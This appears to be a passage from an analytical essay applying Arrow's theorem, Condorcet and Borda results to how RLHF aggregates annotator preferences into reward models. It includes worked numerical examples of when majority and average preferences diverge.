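Generalisation is a more serious objection, because it may limit which preferences people can have. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of individual rankings. Dai and Fleisig, like Ge and colleagues, assume that each annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features. If there is only one feature, such as length, each annotator wants either more or less of it. Any three responses then have only two possible strict rankings, one the reverse of the other. With an odd number of such annotators, majority rule meets Arrow's other conditions.

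With two features, Arrow's theorem can no longer be avoided in this way. Take three responses with features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). An annotator with weights w₁ and w₂ gives them rewards of 0, w₁ and w₂. All six rankings of these rewards are possible, so the theorem applies to these three responses (own derivation). When a reward model represents responses by thousands of features, there will usually be many such triples. The theorem would stop being a constraint only if people's actual preferences were much more alike than the features allow, which is an empirical question about annotators.

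Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that democratic input is hopeless, because which properties are worth having depends on the decision's purpose. They adapt familiar axioms to scores. Their version of unanimity covers responses and annotators that don't appear in the training data. If every annotator in the population values a above a′ by more than some margin ε, the score of a must exceed that of a′ by more than ε.

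Their version of the Condorcet axiom is less successful. It requires a to score higher than a′ if the average annotator values a more, which they describe as capturing "the idea of majority preference". But the response with the higher average value isn't always the one the majority prefers. If 60% of annotators value a above a′ by 1 point and 40% value a′ above a by 5 points, annotators value a′ more by 1.4 points on average (own derivation). The axiom therefore requires the response with the highest average reward to score highest, and, as explained earlier, developers can't always identify that response from comparisons.

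The surveys published in 2026 accept much of this criticism and still find uses for voting theory. Halpern and colleagues agree that a learned rule has to generalise to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population of users. They mostly ask what a particular training method does, and build on results such as the Borda theorem and the failures of unanimity and clone robustness. Developers can learn more from this approach than from Arrow's theorem, which shows only that reward fitting must violate at least one condition. The Borda theorem shows that reward fitting violates independence, and how to predict when a third response will change the order of two others.

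Arrow's theorem applies in full to any method that turns rankings of a fixed list of responses into rewards. An and Du call results like Arrow's "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF, which is too weak for that case but fair for the whole pipeline. As they point out, the model changes while developers are still collecting data, so the annotators' next ballot contains responses that earlier ballots helped produce. Arrow's theorem is about different profiles over one fixed list, so it can't describe how votes change the list. The results about clones and sampling are more relevant to that process because they concern what happens to the ranking when the list changes.
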